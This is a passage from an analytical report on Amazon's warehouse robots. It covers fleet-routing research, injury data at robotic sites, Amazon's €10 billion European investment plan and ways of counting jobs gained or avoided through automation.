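Other research makes 10% plausible but doesn't confirm it. Tokekar, Benosman and colleagues (2026) tested a different method for Amazon Robotics in *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations*, using simulated floors with hundreds to more than a thousand robots. When the shelf a worker needs is buried in a block of shelves, robots can either carry the obstructing shelves to another block, which fills the travel lanes, or shuffle them within the block, which takes longer. The planner chooses between these options based on a penalty setting. The new method slowly raises and lowers that setting, measures how throughput responds, and moves the setting in the direction that increases throughput.

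Throughput was 5.0% higher on average than with fixed settings carried over from a different map or fleet size, and 8.4% higher when half the workstations logged off partway through. The effect of a change took about four minutes to appear, which shows how far the effects of a local choice can spread. A robot that takes the quickest way to free one shelf may slow down robots whose paths it never crosses.

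These are gains in throughput rather than travel time. If robots spend 60% of each job traveling, cutting travel time by 10% would raise throughput by about 6%, which is within the range of Amazon's own simulations. Amazon does not seem to have published a test of the 10% figure for DeepFleet since 2025.

### When people share the floor

The floors in DeepFleet's training data are unlike the ones the new Proteus will cross. Warehouse Automation's *How Amazon robots continuously get smarter* describes Amazon's site in Kent, Washington, where more than 3,000 robots follow codes on the floor. Technicians clearing the floor wear a vest that signals nearby robots to stop. People are therefore rare on such a floor, and the system can detect them.

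Proteus has to work around people who walk where they like, stop to talk and leave things in the way. The DeepFleet models take in data on robots, objects and floor locations, but not on people. Amazon's researchers note that the robot-centric design can accept new kinds of object, so they could add people if they had data on where people are. Most warehouses don't collect that data, according to Li, Zhao and Zhang, because giving every worker a tracking device is expensive. Proteus robots could report the people they detect, but each robot detects only those near it.

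Li, Zhao and Zhang's simulations show that fleet software can perform badly when robots depend on people. Fifty workers loaded and unloaded the robots, and each robot had to stand still until a worker arrived and spent ten seconds on the job. In a narrow aisle, a waiting robot blocks the robots behind it. The software had one second to plan each step, and if it ran out of time, the whole fleet stood still for that second.

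Several established planners performed very poorly under these conditions. Even on the smallest layout, the performance of two families of methods fell sharply beyond 60 robots, and at 100 robots they completed no more than a tenth of the jobs they had managed at their best. On larger layouts, two of which came from scans of real warehouses, they completed almost none. Much of the trouble came from searching for routes through temporarily blocked aisles, because a program may have to try every possibility before it can conclude that no route exists.

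CARVS, the researchers' own method, first checks whether a robot can reach its destination. If the robot can't, CARVS sends it to a nearby waiting place where it won't cut off other robots. Two robots on their way to collect goods can also swap jobs if each is in the other's path. With 100 robots on the largest layout, these changes together at least doubled the number of completed jobs compared with the nearest-job rule alone.

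This is relevant to Proteus because a robot that stops for a person also becomes an obstacle for an unknown length of time. But the simulated people never blocked a robot's path, and the planner considered only collisions between robots, so the experiment covers waiting for people but not avoiding them.

In *Conflict Mitigation in Shared Environments using Flow-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Heuer, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested software that helps robots avoid people. It learns from past records how people usually move through each part of a building, then penalizes robot routes that go against that flow. It doesn't need to know where anyone currently is. In simulations, it reduced the number of times a robot and a person came too close by up to 55%, with little change in completed jobs, though planning usually took longer. It also reduced conflicts when the researchers replayed recorded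 movements of people in a shopping mall.

In the warehouse layout, it did not help when people walked both ways along the aisles, because there was no clear flow to learn. When the researchers made the aisles one-way for people, conflicts dropped significantly. Amazon could do the same with floor markings, if workers were willing to walk farther.

The traffic problem may also be smaller for Proteus than for the fleets in these studies. Twenty cart carriers spread across a large building would seldom meet one another, and their delays would come mainly from people and blocked aisles. When Amazon announced DeepFleet, it promised to make its "entire fleet" smarter. That would include Proteus if taken literally, but the company has not said whether DeepFleet will direct the new robot. To direct it, the most useful training data would be the original Proteus's trips, though trips around docks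 would show little about the aisles around packing stations.

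## Injury records from warehouses with robots

Amazon presents Proteus as a way to prevent injuries as well as move goods. In its account of its 2025 injury data, the company wrote that the robot reduces "the need to push or pull bulky loads". This is plausible because a loaded GoCart can weigh nearly 400 kg, and musculoskeletal disorders (strains and sprains from heavy lifting, awkward postures or repeated movements) make up more than half of Amazon's recordable injuries.

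Amazon made a similar argument for its earlier Kiva robots. In Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren’t so sure* (2023), Eric Frumin, health and safety director at the union coalition Strategic Organizing Center, recalled that the robots were supposed to spare workers from walking around to stock and pick items. They did take over much of the walking, but the remaining work became faster and more repetitive.

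### Collisions and pace

A robot can injure people directly, by hitting them or by damaging something dangerous. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) describes how an automated machine punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey in December 2018. Twenty-four workers went to the hospital, one of them in critical condition, and 30 more needed treatment at the scene.

Nobody seems to have a good count of robot accidents. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a search for "robot" in accident records that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had kept since 1984. The search returned only 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal. The records probably leave out most minor collisions, since so many of the accidents found were fatal.

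Robots can also injure people indirectly, by changing the pace of work. Carrier Management (2020) reported that Amazon expected workers in traditional warehouses to grab and scan about 100 items an hour, and those in robotic ones as many as 400, or one every nine seconds. When drive units bring the shelves to workers, they no longer get to rest their arms and backs while walking between items.

Proteus probably affects workers' pace less than robots that bring items to one worker all day, because it moves whole carts. But if carts reach a packing line sooner, managers may expect packers to empty them sooner.

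### What counts as an injury

US employers report injuries as a rate per 100 full-time workers:

injury rate = cases × 200,000 / hours worked

The rate of recordable cases is the number of cases per 200,000 hours worked, which is how much 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A site with 60 cases in 2 million hours has a rate of 6. A case is recordable if it leads to death, days away from work, restricted work or a transfer to another job, medical treatment beyond first aid, or loss of consciousness.

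"Serious injury" has no single definition. Reveal, a news organization whose investigation appears in the AI Incident Database, counted injuries that led to days off or job restrictions. Amazon's lost-time rate includes only injuries that keep someone off work for at least a day. If a packer strained a shoulder and spent two weeks on light duty, Reveal would count the injury as serious, but it would not appear in Amazon's lost-time rate.

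The Nation (2024) reported that the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, found 5.1 light-duty cases per 100 workers at Amazon, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the warehouse industry. Amazon replied that the reporting categories are "subjective" and that its competitors report under different codes. Light duty may suit an injured worker, but a company that uses it more will have a lower lost-time rate even if just as many people get hurt.

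Employers also count the injuries themselves, and, as NELP's *Amazon’s Outsized Role* (2024) notes, OSHA does not validate the numbers. Gutelius and Pinto (2023) avoided this problem in *Pain Points* by surveying Amazon's US warehouse workers. Of these workers, 41% said they had been injured on the job, as did 51% of those with more than three years at the company (Day, 2023, *Half of Amazon’s warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years*). These figures cover a worker's whole time at Amazon and can include injuries that never reached a company log, so they can't be compared directly with an annual rate.

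### Sites with robots and sites without them

The most careful comparison, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran's 2025 working paper *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, associated robots with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. It used data from more than 140 US Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, were those that made people miss work. Non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to light duty.

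The repository record lists Burtch and colleagues' method as "difference-in-differences-in-differences". This generally means comparing how injuries change in one group with how they change in another, then using a third comparison to remove influences that affect both. It is better than comparing raw rates because the result isn't distorted if one site was always more dangerous than another. It can still mislead if something else changed at the robotic sites at the same time, such as a wave of new hires.

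Whether robots raised or lowered the total number of injuries depends on the starting mix of severe and non-severe cases. If a site without robots had three of each per 100 workers, applying the two percentages would give 1.8 severe and 5.3 non-severe cases with robots, raising the total from 6 to about 7.1. The total would fall only if the site started with fewer than about 52 non-severe cases for every 100 severe ones.

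Burtch and colleagues attribute the additional minor injuries at least partly to a faster pace. Minor injuries rose most sharply around Amazon's annual Prime Day sale and the winter holidays. The researchers also analyzed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), people at robotic sites described the work as "not physically exhausting", but some had to pick two to three times as many items as workers elsewhere. Anonymous posts are weak evidence of how common these experiences are, but they fit the pattern in the injury records.

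Simpler comparisons contradict one another. OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites the Strategic Organizing Center's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at other Amazon sites. Amazon reported that its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable and lost-time injuries than its other sites in 2022. Retail Brew gave the differences as 15% and 18%, respectively.

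| Source | Years | Injuries counted | Sites with robots, compared with sites without |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnLabor | 2019 | Serious | More than 54% higher |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | With days off | 40% lower |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Without days off | 77% higher |
| Retail Brew | 2022 | All recordable | 15% lower |
| Retail Brew | 2022 | With days off | 18% lower |

Different definitions explain part of the disagreement. If the union researchers counted light-duty cases as serious, as Reveal did, their figure could rise while injuries with days off fell. But Amazon's recordable rate also includes light-duty cases, so definitions can't explain why that rate was lower at robotic sites in 2022. Conditions may have changed after 2019, or the two sides may have used different buildings as the comparison group.

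A raw comparison of injury rates at sites with and without robots can't isolate the effect of the robots, because the sites differ in other ways. Amazon tends to put robots in newer and busier sites, where a faster pace and less experienced staff could raise the injury rate anyway. But robotic sites also usually handle smaller items, while workers at many other sites lift large and heavy ones, which would make robots look safer than they are.

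### The Senate investigation and Amazon's reply

The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) gives the most detailed view inside Amazon. Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of the company, chaired the committee. Its majority staff spent 18 months on the report, interviewing 135 workers and obtaining 285 documents from Amazon. Workers who volunteer for such interviews may have had worse experiences than most, so the internal documents are the stronger evidence.

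Part of the dispute is about which warehouses to compare Amazon with. The committee calculated a rate of 6.54 recordable cases per 100 workers at Amazon's US warehouses in 2023, against 4.8 for the industry. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees, where the rate was 5.4. Amazon argued in its reply that this was fair because the buildings it includes have 1,400 employees on average. But Amazon employed nearly 80% of the people working in US warehouses with at least 1,000 employees, so the comparison was largely with its own warehouses.

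Amazon also pointed out that its recordable rate had fallen by 28% since 2019 and its lost-time rate by 75%. The committee objected that 2019 was an unusually bad year, with a rate 24% higher than in 2017. The objection is fair, but the committee's own figures imply a rate of about 7.3 in 2017, so the rate still fell by about 10% between 2017 and 2023.

The two sides disagree most about pace. Workers at robotic sites told the committee that Amazon expected them to stow up to 350 items an hour or pick up to 450. Amazon says its expectations are reasonable and reflect what teams at each site are achieving. It also argues that speed doesn't cause injuries, because injuries fell as deliveries got faster. But Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to moving products closer to customers. If so, deliveries could have sped up without workers picking faster, so the trend isn't evidence about whether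 picking faster is dangerous.

Amazon's researchers had studied that question several times. In 2022, an internal business intelligence team found a "strong correlation" between productivity and injuries at robotic sites, but a weak correlation or none in several other kinds of building. An Amazon witness later criticized the analysis for leaving out factors such as how long people had worked there.

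Another internal team, Project Soteria, began in 2020 by studying why injuries had dropped early in the pandemic. It linked the drop to two temporary policies, a pause in discipline for slow work and more time off. So much else changed in those months that the effect of either policy would be hard to isolate. The team later proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new set of shelves reached a worker at a robotic site.

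Amazon asked economists and scientists from another team, Core AI, to check the work. They concluded that faster workers were injured less and suggested that some people are both slower and more prone to injury. New employees might well be both. But Core AI could not follow individuals over time, so some workers may have been slow because they were already hurt. It also had no data on the speeds Amazon expected of workers. Amazon then dropped the proposed trial of longer gaps, which could have shown more directly whether slowing the robots prevents injuries.

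A third effort, Project Elderwand, set an upper limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift to protect workers' backs. Pickers at robotic sites averaged 2,398. The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%, the same percentage by which picks would fall, so it seems to have assumed that risk rises in proportion to picks. But it also found that each additional 100 items raised injury risk by only 0.7% to 0.9%. At that rate, the limit would reduce risk by roughly 3% to 4%.

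Amazon says a pilot showed that forced breaks were ineffective, but an Amazon witness testified that the software had been unable to enforce the limit on picks. The pilot therefore didn't show whether fewer picks would prevent injuries.

Amazon's strongest point is a ruling in Washington State. After six weeks of testimony, a judge threw out the state's safety citations, finding that the state had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous. Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal. The ruling counts against the committee's more sweeping conclusions, but it doesn't show that the pace is safe, because the state had the burden of proof.

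### The newest figures

Amazon's injury rate has fallen again since the Senate report. The company reported that its recordable injury rate in US warehousing in 2025 was 16% lower than in 2024 and 39% lower than in 2019. Its lost-time rate was 79% lower than in 2019 but had not changed since 2024.

The Senate committee put the 2019 injury rate at 9.01. Amazon's reported 39% drop since then implies a rate of about 5.5 in 2025. Its reported 16% drop from 2024 to 2025 implies a rate of about 6.5 in 2024, almost the same as in 2023. Progress in US warehouses therefore seems to have stalled in 2024 before resuming in 2025.

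The stall is consistent with the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025), which analyzes the data Amazon submitted to OSHA for 2024. The union researchers found that 38% of Amazon's US workers were at sites where the recordable injury rate had risen since 2023, and they put the company's serious injury rate at nearly twice that of other warehouses. They also noted that Amazon had promised in 2021 to halve its injury rate by 2025. Amazon missed that target in US warehousing, even measured from 2019, the worst year the committee examined.

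Amazon and unions have opposing interests in how safe the company looks, but both rely largely on its injury records. They differ mainly in what they count and whom they compare Amazon with. Neither the overall decline in Amazon's injury rate nor the gap between its rate and its competitors' isolates the effect of robots.

Proteus can account for very little of the 2025 improvement. It works at 25 US sites, while Amazon reported injuries for 419 US warehouses in 2023. Halving all injuries at those 25 sites would lower the overall rate by about 3% if they are of average size, or by about 6% if they are twice the average size.

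### Proteus and Europe

Amazon's safety account gives no injury rate for sites with Proteus or for the dock areas where the robot works. Burtch and colleagues' data end in 2020, two years before Amazon introduced Proteus. Their results mostly concern robots that bring goods to people, and may not apply to one that moves carts workers would otherwise push.

The new Proteus could reduce strain on workers or add to it. Pushing a heavy cart is hard on the back, but a short trip with a light one gives someone who packs all day a change of movement. When Amazon tested job rotation at a Washington warehouse in 2021, musculoskeletal disorders fell by 50% among pickers who spent at least a quarter of their shift on another task. If the robot takes over the trips between workstations and managers fill the time with more packing, some of the benefit could disappear.

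Amazon's account also has no separate rate for Europe. Its worldwide recordable rate, which fell by 43% in six years, combines European sites with all the others. Comparing Europe with the US would be difficult anyway, because the EU's main accident statistics count only accidents that keep someone off work for more than three days, and many US recordable cases would not meet that threshold.

Research on European factories is mixed. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites one study linking robots to fewer work injuries in Germany and another linking them to more sick leave in Norwegian manufacturing. The Norwegian study also found more musculoskeletal problems among workers in routine manual jobs and more injuries among maintenance staff. Factory robots often work behind fences and do quite different jobs from Proteus, which moves carts, so neither result is a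 good predictor of its effect on injuries.

### What Amazon would have to publish

A site's total injury rate is too crude a measure to show Proteus's effect on injuries. Suppose a site has 1,000 full-time workers and 60 recordable cases a year, of which 33 are strains, and pushing carts causes a tenth of those strains. If Proteus eliminated all the cart-pushing strains, the site would have about three fewer cases a year, but chance alone can easily move the total by eight from one year to the next. Even across 25 such sites, the expected drop would be about 80 cases out of 1,500, and ordinary variation between two years could obscure it.

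To show whether Proteus makes dock work safer, Amazon would have to publish injuries by task and cause. The most useful figure would be the number of strains from pushing and pulling carts per 200,000 hours of dock work, before and after Proteus arrived. Amazon would also need to publish the same figure for similar docks without the robot, since injuries have been falling across the company. Light-duty cases should be listed separately from lost-time cases, so that a change in how managers place injured workers isn't mistaken for a change in safety.

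To measure the harm the robot might add, Amazon would also have to count collisions, near misses, and injuries from falling loads or dodging a cart, all per hour of robot operation. A safety certificate can't replace this count. Amazon should also report how many items workers near the robots handled per hour before and after the robots arrived, to show whether the pace changed.

Amazon probably has much of this information already, since it logs injuries and tracks output closely. In Europe, it could record cart injuries and work pace at the first sites before the new Proteus arrives, then stagger the rollout so that some docks get the robot several months after others. During those months, it could compare injuries at docks with and without the robot.

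## The €10 billion plan in the public record

Amazon has published little about the investment plan that includes the new Proteus. It announced on June 4 that it would spend more than €10 billion "over the next few years" to enlarge and update its European fulfillment network. It also planned to add 25,000 people to its European fulfillment center workforce "in the coming years".

### A promise without an end date

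Neither phrase gives an end date, so there is no deadline to judge Amazon against, and the yearly amount is unknown. Spending €10 billion over three years would average about €3.3 billion a year, and over five years, €2 billion.

Amazon did not break the €10 billion down by country, or between robots and buildings. Min reported that part of it would go toward robotics and automation, and that the plan also covered larger, better-equipped fulfillment centers. Retail Gazette called the plan a "European robotics push" in its headline, which could suggest that robots will get all of the money.

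The jobs pledge, to grow the workforce by 25,000, is a little more precise. It should mean that Amazon ends up with 25,000 more people than it has now, after replacing everyone who leaves. The Robot Report wrote that Amazon plans to hire 25,000 more employees, which is looser because a warehouse with high staff turnover can hire thousands of people without growing.

Checking the stricter version requires the number of people who worked in Amazon's European fulfillment centers in June 2026. Amazon gave only its total of 230,000 employees in Europe, which includes people in its other businesses. The pledge would raise that total by about 11%.

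### Inside the plan and beside it

Amazon made many announcements at Dartford. Its own texts include three robots and the 25,000 jobs in the €10 billion plan and present the other items separately.

| Item | What Amazon announced | Relation to the €10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| New Proteus | Deployment in Europe in the first half of 2027 | Included |
| STARK | Expansion to 15 European sites by 2027 | Included |
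| Vulcan | Expansion to more European sites | Included |
| Jobs | 25,000 more fulfillment center workers | Included |
| Sub-same-day delivery | More than 25 European locations in 2026 | Announced the same day; link unclear |
| Amazon Now | Expansion to Manchester and Birmingham in 2026 | Announced the same day; link unclear |
| Career Choice | $1 billion for training worldwide by 2030 | Separate |

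Amazon got the idea for STARK, the arm that loads totes onto carts, from one of its operations employees. According to The Robot Report, the system uses a FANUC CRX-30iA, an industrial arm that limits its own force and power so it can work near people. Amazon aims to expand STARK from the Barcelona pilot to 15 sites by 2027. This is the most specific commitment in the plan, but "by 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of that year, and Amazon did not say how many arms each site would get.

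Vulcan picks items from crowded storage and puts items away. It is Amazon's first robot with a sense of touch. Touch helps because a camera can't see behind the items at the front of a full bin, and a gripper that pushes too hard may crush something. Amazon developed Vulcan for a site in Spokane, Washington, and wrote in June that it "has expanded" to more complex picking in Hamburg. The robot was therefore already in Hamburg when Amazon announced the plan, so any further expansion must be at other sites, which Amazon has not named. Amazon's June texts did not give a speed or success rate for Vulcan or STARK.

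Sub-same-day delivery lets customers order as late as 5 p.m. and receive their goods by 10 p.m. Each sub-same-day site stores and packs goods and sends them directly to nearby customers, so spending on these sites could reasonably count as fulfillment spending, though Amazon did not say whether it does.

Reports also differ on how many of the sites are new. Reuters reported, in a story carried by Euronext, that Amazon would launch more than 25 sites in Europe this year. Amazon wrote that it planned to "reach" more than 25 locations, and that it already had such technology in London, Berlin, Munich, Madrid and Milan. That total may therefore include existing sites.

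Amazon Now delivers groceries and other essentials within 30 minutes from very small warehouses close to where people live. It already covers parts of London.

The $1 billion for training is the easiest item to separate from the plan because it is a worldwide fund. Amazon did not say how much of it is for Europe. The money is part of a $2.5 billion program called Future Ready 2030. Career Choice pays for employees to study subjects such as software development, logistics and mechatronics (combined mechanical and electronic engineering).

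### What Amazon counts as investment

The €10 billion is small compared with Amazon's other investment figures for Europe. The company says it invested more than €60 billion there in 2025. If spent evenly over four years, the new money would equal about 4% of that amount each year. Amazon also says its plan for data centers in Spain alone is worth €33.7 billion.

In a results statement, Amazon also forecast about $200 billion of capital expenditure worldwide in 2026. The €10 billion is $11.6 billion at the exchange rate The Robot Report used in June, or about 6% of that forecast. Spread over four years, it would be about 1.5% of the forecast each year.

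These two comparisons use different measures. Capital expenditure is money spent on things that last, such as buildings, machines and computer servers. Amazon's European "investment" totals include much more. On a page about its British business in 2019, Amazon said its direct investments covered both capital and operating expenditure, "such as the jobs we create in the UK".

Amazon still seems to count employees' pay as investment. *Amazon übertrifft Investitionsmeilenstein von 100 Milliarden Euro* (2026), a company release distributed by APA-OTS, includes pay in the more than €100 billion Amazon had invested in Germany since 2010. Chronicle.lu reported that Amazon's 2025 total for Luxembourg also included pay.

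The €60 billion for Europe appears to be a sum of such national totals. Amazon says it invested more than €40 billion in the European Union in 2025. According to Reuters' *Amazon invests $20 billion in UK in 2025* (2026), Amazon invested over £15 billion (about €17 billion) in Britain. The two figures total at least €57 billion.

If all €60 billion had been capital expenditure, Europe would have received more than half of Amazon's worldwide total for 2025. According to Euronext's Reuters story, the $200 billion forecast was an increase of more than 50%, so the 2025 total must have been below about $133 billion, and €60 billion is about $70 billion. Such a large European share is hard to believe because so many of Amazon's warehouses and data centers are in the United States.

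Britain provides a more direct check. In its UK tax report, Amazon put its British capital investment in 2025 at more than £2 billion, using figures from a study by the accounting firm PwC. That is about 13% of the £15 billion it described as invested. PwC may define capital investment more narrowly than Amazon's accounts do, for example in how it treats leased buildings, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

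Amazon has not said which definition applies to the €10 billion. It says the money will expand and modernize fulfillment centers, which suggests that most of it is for buildings and machines. The plan could still include pay for the 25,000 new workers, since Amazon describes them as part of the investment. Its full-time logistics employees in Germany earn an average of €41,600 a year after two years, according to APA-OTS. At that salary, paying 25,000 people would cost about €1 billion a year. If Amazon hired them evenly over four years, their pay over those four years would total about €2.1 billion, or a fifth of the plan. Lower wages in countries such as Poland would reduce this figure, and employers' social contributions would raise it.

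The plan probably doesn't include the pay of existing warehouse staff. Three years' pay for 100,000 people at the German salary would come to about €12.5 billion, more than the plan's €10 billion. Buildings and machines therefore probably make up a larger share of the €10 billion than of the €60 billion, and comparing the two makes the plan look smaller than it is.

### Overlap with pledges for single countries

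Amazon had already promised large sums to several European countries, partly for warehouses. Amazon (2025) pledged £40 billion for Britain from 2025 through 2027. The pledge covers four new fulfillment centers, new delivery stations, and upgrades to a network of more than 100 operations buildings. It also covers staff pay, two London office buildings, the redevelopment of a film studio, and part of an £8 billion data-center pledge from 2024. Amazon acknowledged the overlap with the 2024 pledge, and it also counted 2,000 previously announced jobs at a center in Hull.

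The British pledge almost certainly overlaps with the June plan. Min includes Britain in the European fulfillment network, and the British pledge already covers upgrades to Amazon's warehouses there until the end of 2027. If Amazon modernizes a British fulfillment center next year, the spending will fall under both. The June plan can add to the £40 billion already promised to Britain only if Amazon spends more than that amount or continues after 2027.

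Amazon's earlier German pledge probably overlaps much less with the 2026 plan. Amazon (2024) promised €10 billion for Germany, the same headline figure as the 2026 plan for all of Europe. Of the German money, €8.8 billion was for the data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, by 2026. That left €1.2 billion for everything else.

Amazon counted the jobs in that announcement loosely. It said it was creating 4,000 jobs "this year" at three new fulfillment centers, but one of them had opened in August 2023, ten months before the announcement.

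In a newer and more relevant pledge, Amazon announced in October that it would invest more than €16 billion in Germany in 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon plans to make a €16bn investment in Germany in 2027*). The investment includes €4.8 billion for AWS, a second robotics and AI laboratory in Berlin, and upgrades to six warehouses. Amazon said the logistics projects would create more than 3,000 jobs.

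Five days earlier, in the release that APA-OTS distributed, Amazon had attributed more than 3,000 new logistics jobs to investments it had already announced. These are presumably the same jobs. The total is also less of an increase than it sounds. Amazon invested €15 billion in Germany in 2025, and its pledge for 2027 is about 7% higher, so much of the pledge may pay for another year of running the German business.

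The six warehouse upgrades fit the kind of work the June plan describes, though Stanciuc doesn't link the two. According to Ecommerce News, Amazon also pledged more than €1 billion for Belgium until 2028, partly for logistics.

The €10 billion is probably a regional total that includes the fulfillment parts of these national pledges, at least from 2026 onward. Amazon has not described it as additional to them, and a separate total would have to exclude warehouse projects in two of the company's largest European markets. Adding the European and national pledges would therefore count some of the money twice.

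Funding for the new Proteus may also come from other budgets. The €10 billion is for fulfillment centers, but Amazon also wants the robot to work at delivery sites, for which it has a separate Europe-wide investment in technology.

### Rheinberg, from 140,000 parcels to 600,000

The clearest public figures for a single site are for Rheinberg, a town in western Germany where Amazon is rebuilding a fulfillment center. They appear in *Amazon, Business expansion in Germany* (2026), an entry in a database of large business expansions and job cuts kept by Eurofound, the European Union's agency for living and working conditions. Eurofound compiles the entries from national media and company websites, so the figures probably came from Amazon.

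The center has about 1,000 employees and sends out around 140,000 parcels a week. Amazon is adding an upper floor, conveyors and robots that move shelving, which will more than double the storage to 20 million items. It plans to hire another 1,000 people by the end of August 2028, and the site will then be able to send out up to 600,000 parcels a week. Dividing parcels by employees gives

140,000 / 1,000 = 140 parcels per worker per week now

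600,000 / 2,000 = 300 parcels per worker per week after the expansion

Amazon plans to double the staff, and output per worker would rise by a factor of about 2.1. At the present ratio of workers to parcels, 600,000 parcels would take nearly 4,300 workers.

However, the two parcel figures are not quite comparable, because "up to 600,000" is a maximum, while 140,000 seems to be what the center sends out now. If the rebuilt center runs at 70% of its maximum on average, it will send out 420,000 parcels a week, or 210 per worker, 50% more than today. At 47%, output per worker would be the same as today.

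Two other factors could make the gain look larger than it is. Construction has already begun and may be reducing the current volume. The center may also reach 600,000 only in the busiest weeks of the year, when Amazon usually brings in seasonal workers who may not be counted in the 2,000. A fair comparison would use parcels per hour worked over a whole year before the rebuilding and a whole year after.

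Eurofound connects the expansion to Amazon's digital transformation of its European logistics network. The entry does not mention the €10 billion, so it does not establish that Rheinberg is part of the June plan, although the two sound similar. The robots it describes also move shelves, like Amazon's drive units, rather than carts.

Amazon will spend between €100 million and €999 million on Rheinberg by 2029, according to dpa-AFX's *Amazon baut Logistikzentrum für hohen Millionenbetrag um* (2026), which gives the amount only as a three-digit number of millions.

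### Other sites since June

Details about other European sites have appeared in separate reports. Retail Gazette reported a hub in Peterborough, England, together with the €10 billion plan. Pforzheim, in southwestern Germany, will receive more than €300 million and double its staff, according to Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Amazon investiert mehr als 300 Millionen Euro in Pforzheim* (2026).

In November, Amazon opened a fulfillment center at Contwig, near the French border. dpa-AFX's *Neues Amazon-Logistikzentrum in Rheinland-Pfalz soll 1.500 Jobs bringen* (2026) reported about 1,300 staff at opening. Dobler's *Amazon eröffnet in Contwig ein Logistikzentrum mit bis zu 1.500 Jobs* (2026) gave the cost and the number of robots. This is probably the center that Amazon calls Zweibrücken, after the neighboring town, and had promised to open by the end of the year.

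| Site | Spending | Staff | Robots mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterborough | Not given | 1,400 new jobs | Not given |
| Pforzheim | More than €300 million | To double | Transport robots |
| Rheinberg | €100 million to €999 million by 2029 | From about 1,000 to 2,000 | Mobile shelving |
| Contwig | More than €150 million | About 1,300, rising to 1,500 | 2,500 |

Amazon gave a fuller list of its German sites in the October release distributed by APA-OTS. It expects to finish modernizing Bad Hersfeld, Dortmund and Werne in 2027, while work at Koblenz, Pforzheim and Rheinberg will continue into 2028. Another fulfillment center is under construction at Könnern, in eastern Germany. Amazon had also opened five German delivery stations in the preceding months, but these are not fulfillment centers.

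The spending figures for Pforzheim, Rheinberg and Contwig add up to between €550 million and about €1.45 billion, or about 6% to 15% of the plan if all three sites belong to it. The confirmed jobs, more than 3,000 in German logistics and 1,400 in Peterborough, add up to about 4,400. That is 18% of the 25,000 pledged, if all of them count toward the pledge.

At €150 million each, €10 billion would pay for about 66 centers like Contwig. Amazon must therefore either have many more projects in mind or be counting costs beyond new buildings and their equipment.

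It is also unclear from what date Amazon counts spending toward the €10 billion. The Contwig center opened in November 2026, so it must have been under construction well before Amazon announced the plan in June, and much of the money for it was probably already committed. If Amazon counts the center's whole cost, part of the €10 billion is for work that would have gone ahead without the announcement.

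None of this coverage places the new Proteus at a particular site. Pforzheim's "transport robots" are the nearest match, but the term could equally describe drive units.

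## Studies and documents on robots and warehouse jobs

Amazon plans to put more robots into its European warehouses and add 25,000 people there. It can do both if the warehouses handle enough extra parcels. Even then, it could hire far fewer people than it would have needed without the robots. Much of the dispute over automation at Amazon comes from people counting different things.

### Three ways to count jobs

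Gross hiring is the number of people a company takes on, including replacements for those who leave. The net change in employment is hires minus departures. Avoided hiring is how many more staff a company would have needed to do the same work without new machines. Nobody can observe this number directly because it is hypothetical.

Suppose 300 workers each handle 100 parcels a day, or 30,000 in total. Parcels then double to 60,000, and robots raise output per worker by half, to 150. The warehouse now needs

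60,000 / 150 = 400 workers

which is a third more than before. At the old output per worker, it would have needed 600. Net employment has grown by 100, and the company has avoided hiring 200 people. If 250 of the original workers left in the meantime, gross hiring was 350. The company could truthfully announce 350 hires while a union truthfully complained of 200 missing jobs.

Staff numbers fall only if output per worker grows faster than volume. If parcels had risen by just 20% in this example, the warehouse would need 240 workers. The company could reach that number without dismissing anyone, by not replacing everyone who left.

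Taken literally, Amazon's promised 25,000 jobs are a net increase. Suppose its European fulfillment centers have 100,000 workers now. If parcels rise by 60% and staff rise to 125,000, output per worker goes up by 28%. Amazon would keep its promise while needing 35,000 fewer workers than it would at today's output per worker. Its plan for Rheinberg also has capacity growing faster than staff.

Amazon's employee count also depends on the type of contract. Besides its own employees in Europe, Amazon counts more than 400,000 people in an "extended workforce" that includes contractors and seasonal staff. If it moved 25,000 agency workers onto its own payroll, its employee count would rise, but the number of people working there would stay the same. The June announcement doesn't specify how many of the new jobs will be permanent or full-time.

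### Amazon's internal forecasts

The best evidence on avoided hiring comes from internal Amazon strategy documents from 2024, which the New York Times reported on in October 2025. In them, Amazon's automation team expected the company to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers. *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, a blog post by apicciano, reproduces the Times article.

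Executives had also told the board in 2024 that they hoped to keep the US workforce from growing, even though they expected to sell twice as many products by 2033. The Times estimated that this would avoid hiring more than 600,000 people. Amazon had almost 1.2 million US employees, so it would need about that many more if staff had to grow in line with sales. The Times's figure is about half that, apparently because much of the extra work would need no extra staff even without the new robots, or because the figure covers only part of the workforce.

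The article's main forecasts use different comparisons:

| Forecast or estimate | Size | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| US hiring avoided by 2027 | More than 160,000 people | Hiring otherwise needed |
| US hiring avoided by 2033 | More than 600,000 people | Hiring otherwise needed if sales double |
| Shreveport, Louisiana, 2024 | A quarter fewer workers | The same site without automation |
| Shreveport, 2026 | About half as many workers | The same site without automation |
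| Stone Mountain, Georgia, after rebuilding | Up to 1,200 fewer workers | Its roughly 4,000 workers in 2025 |

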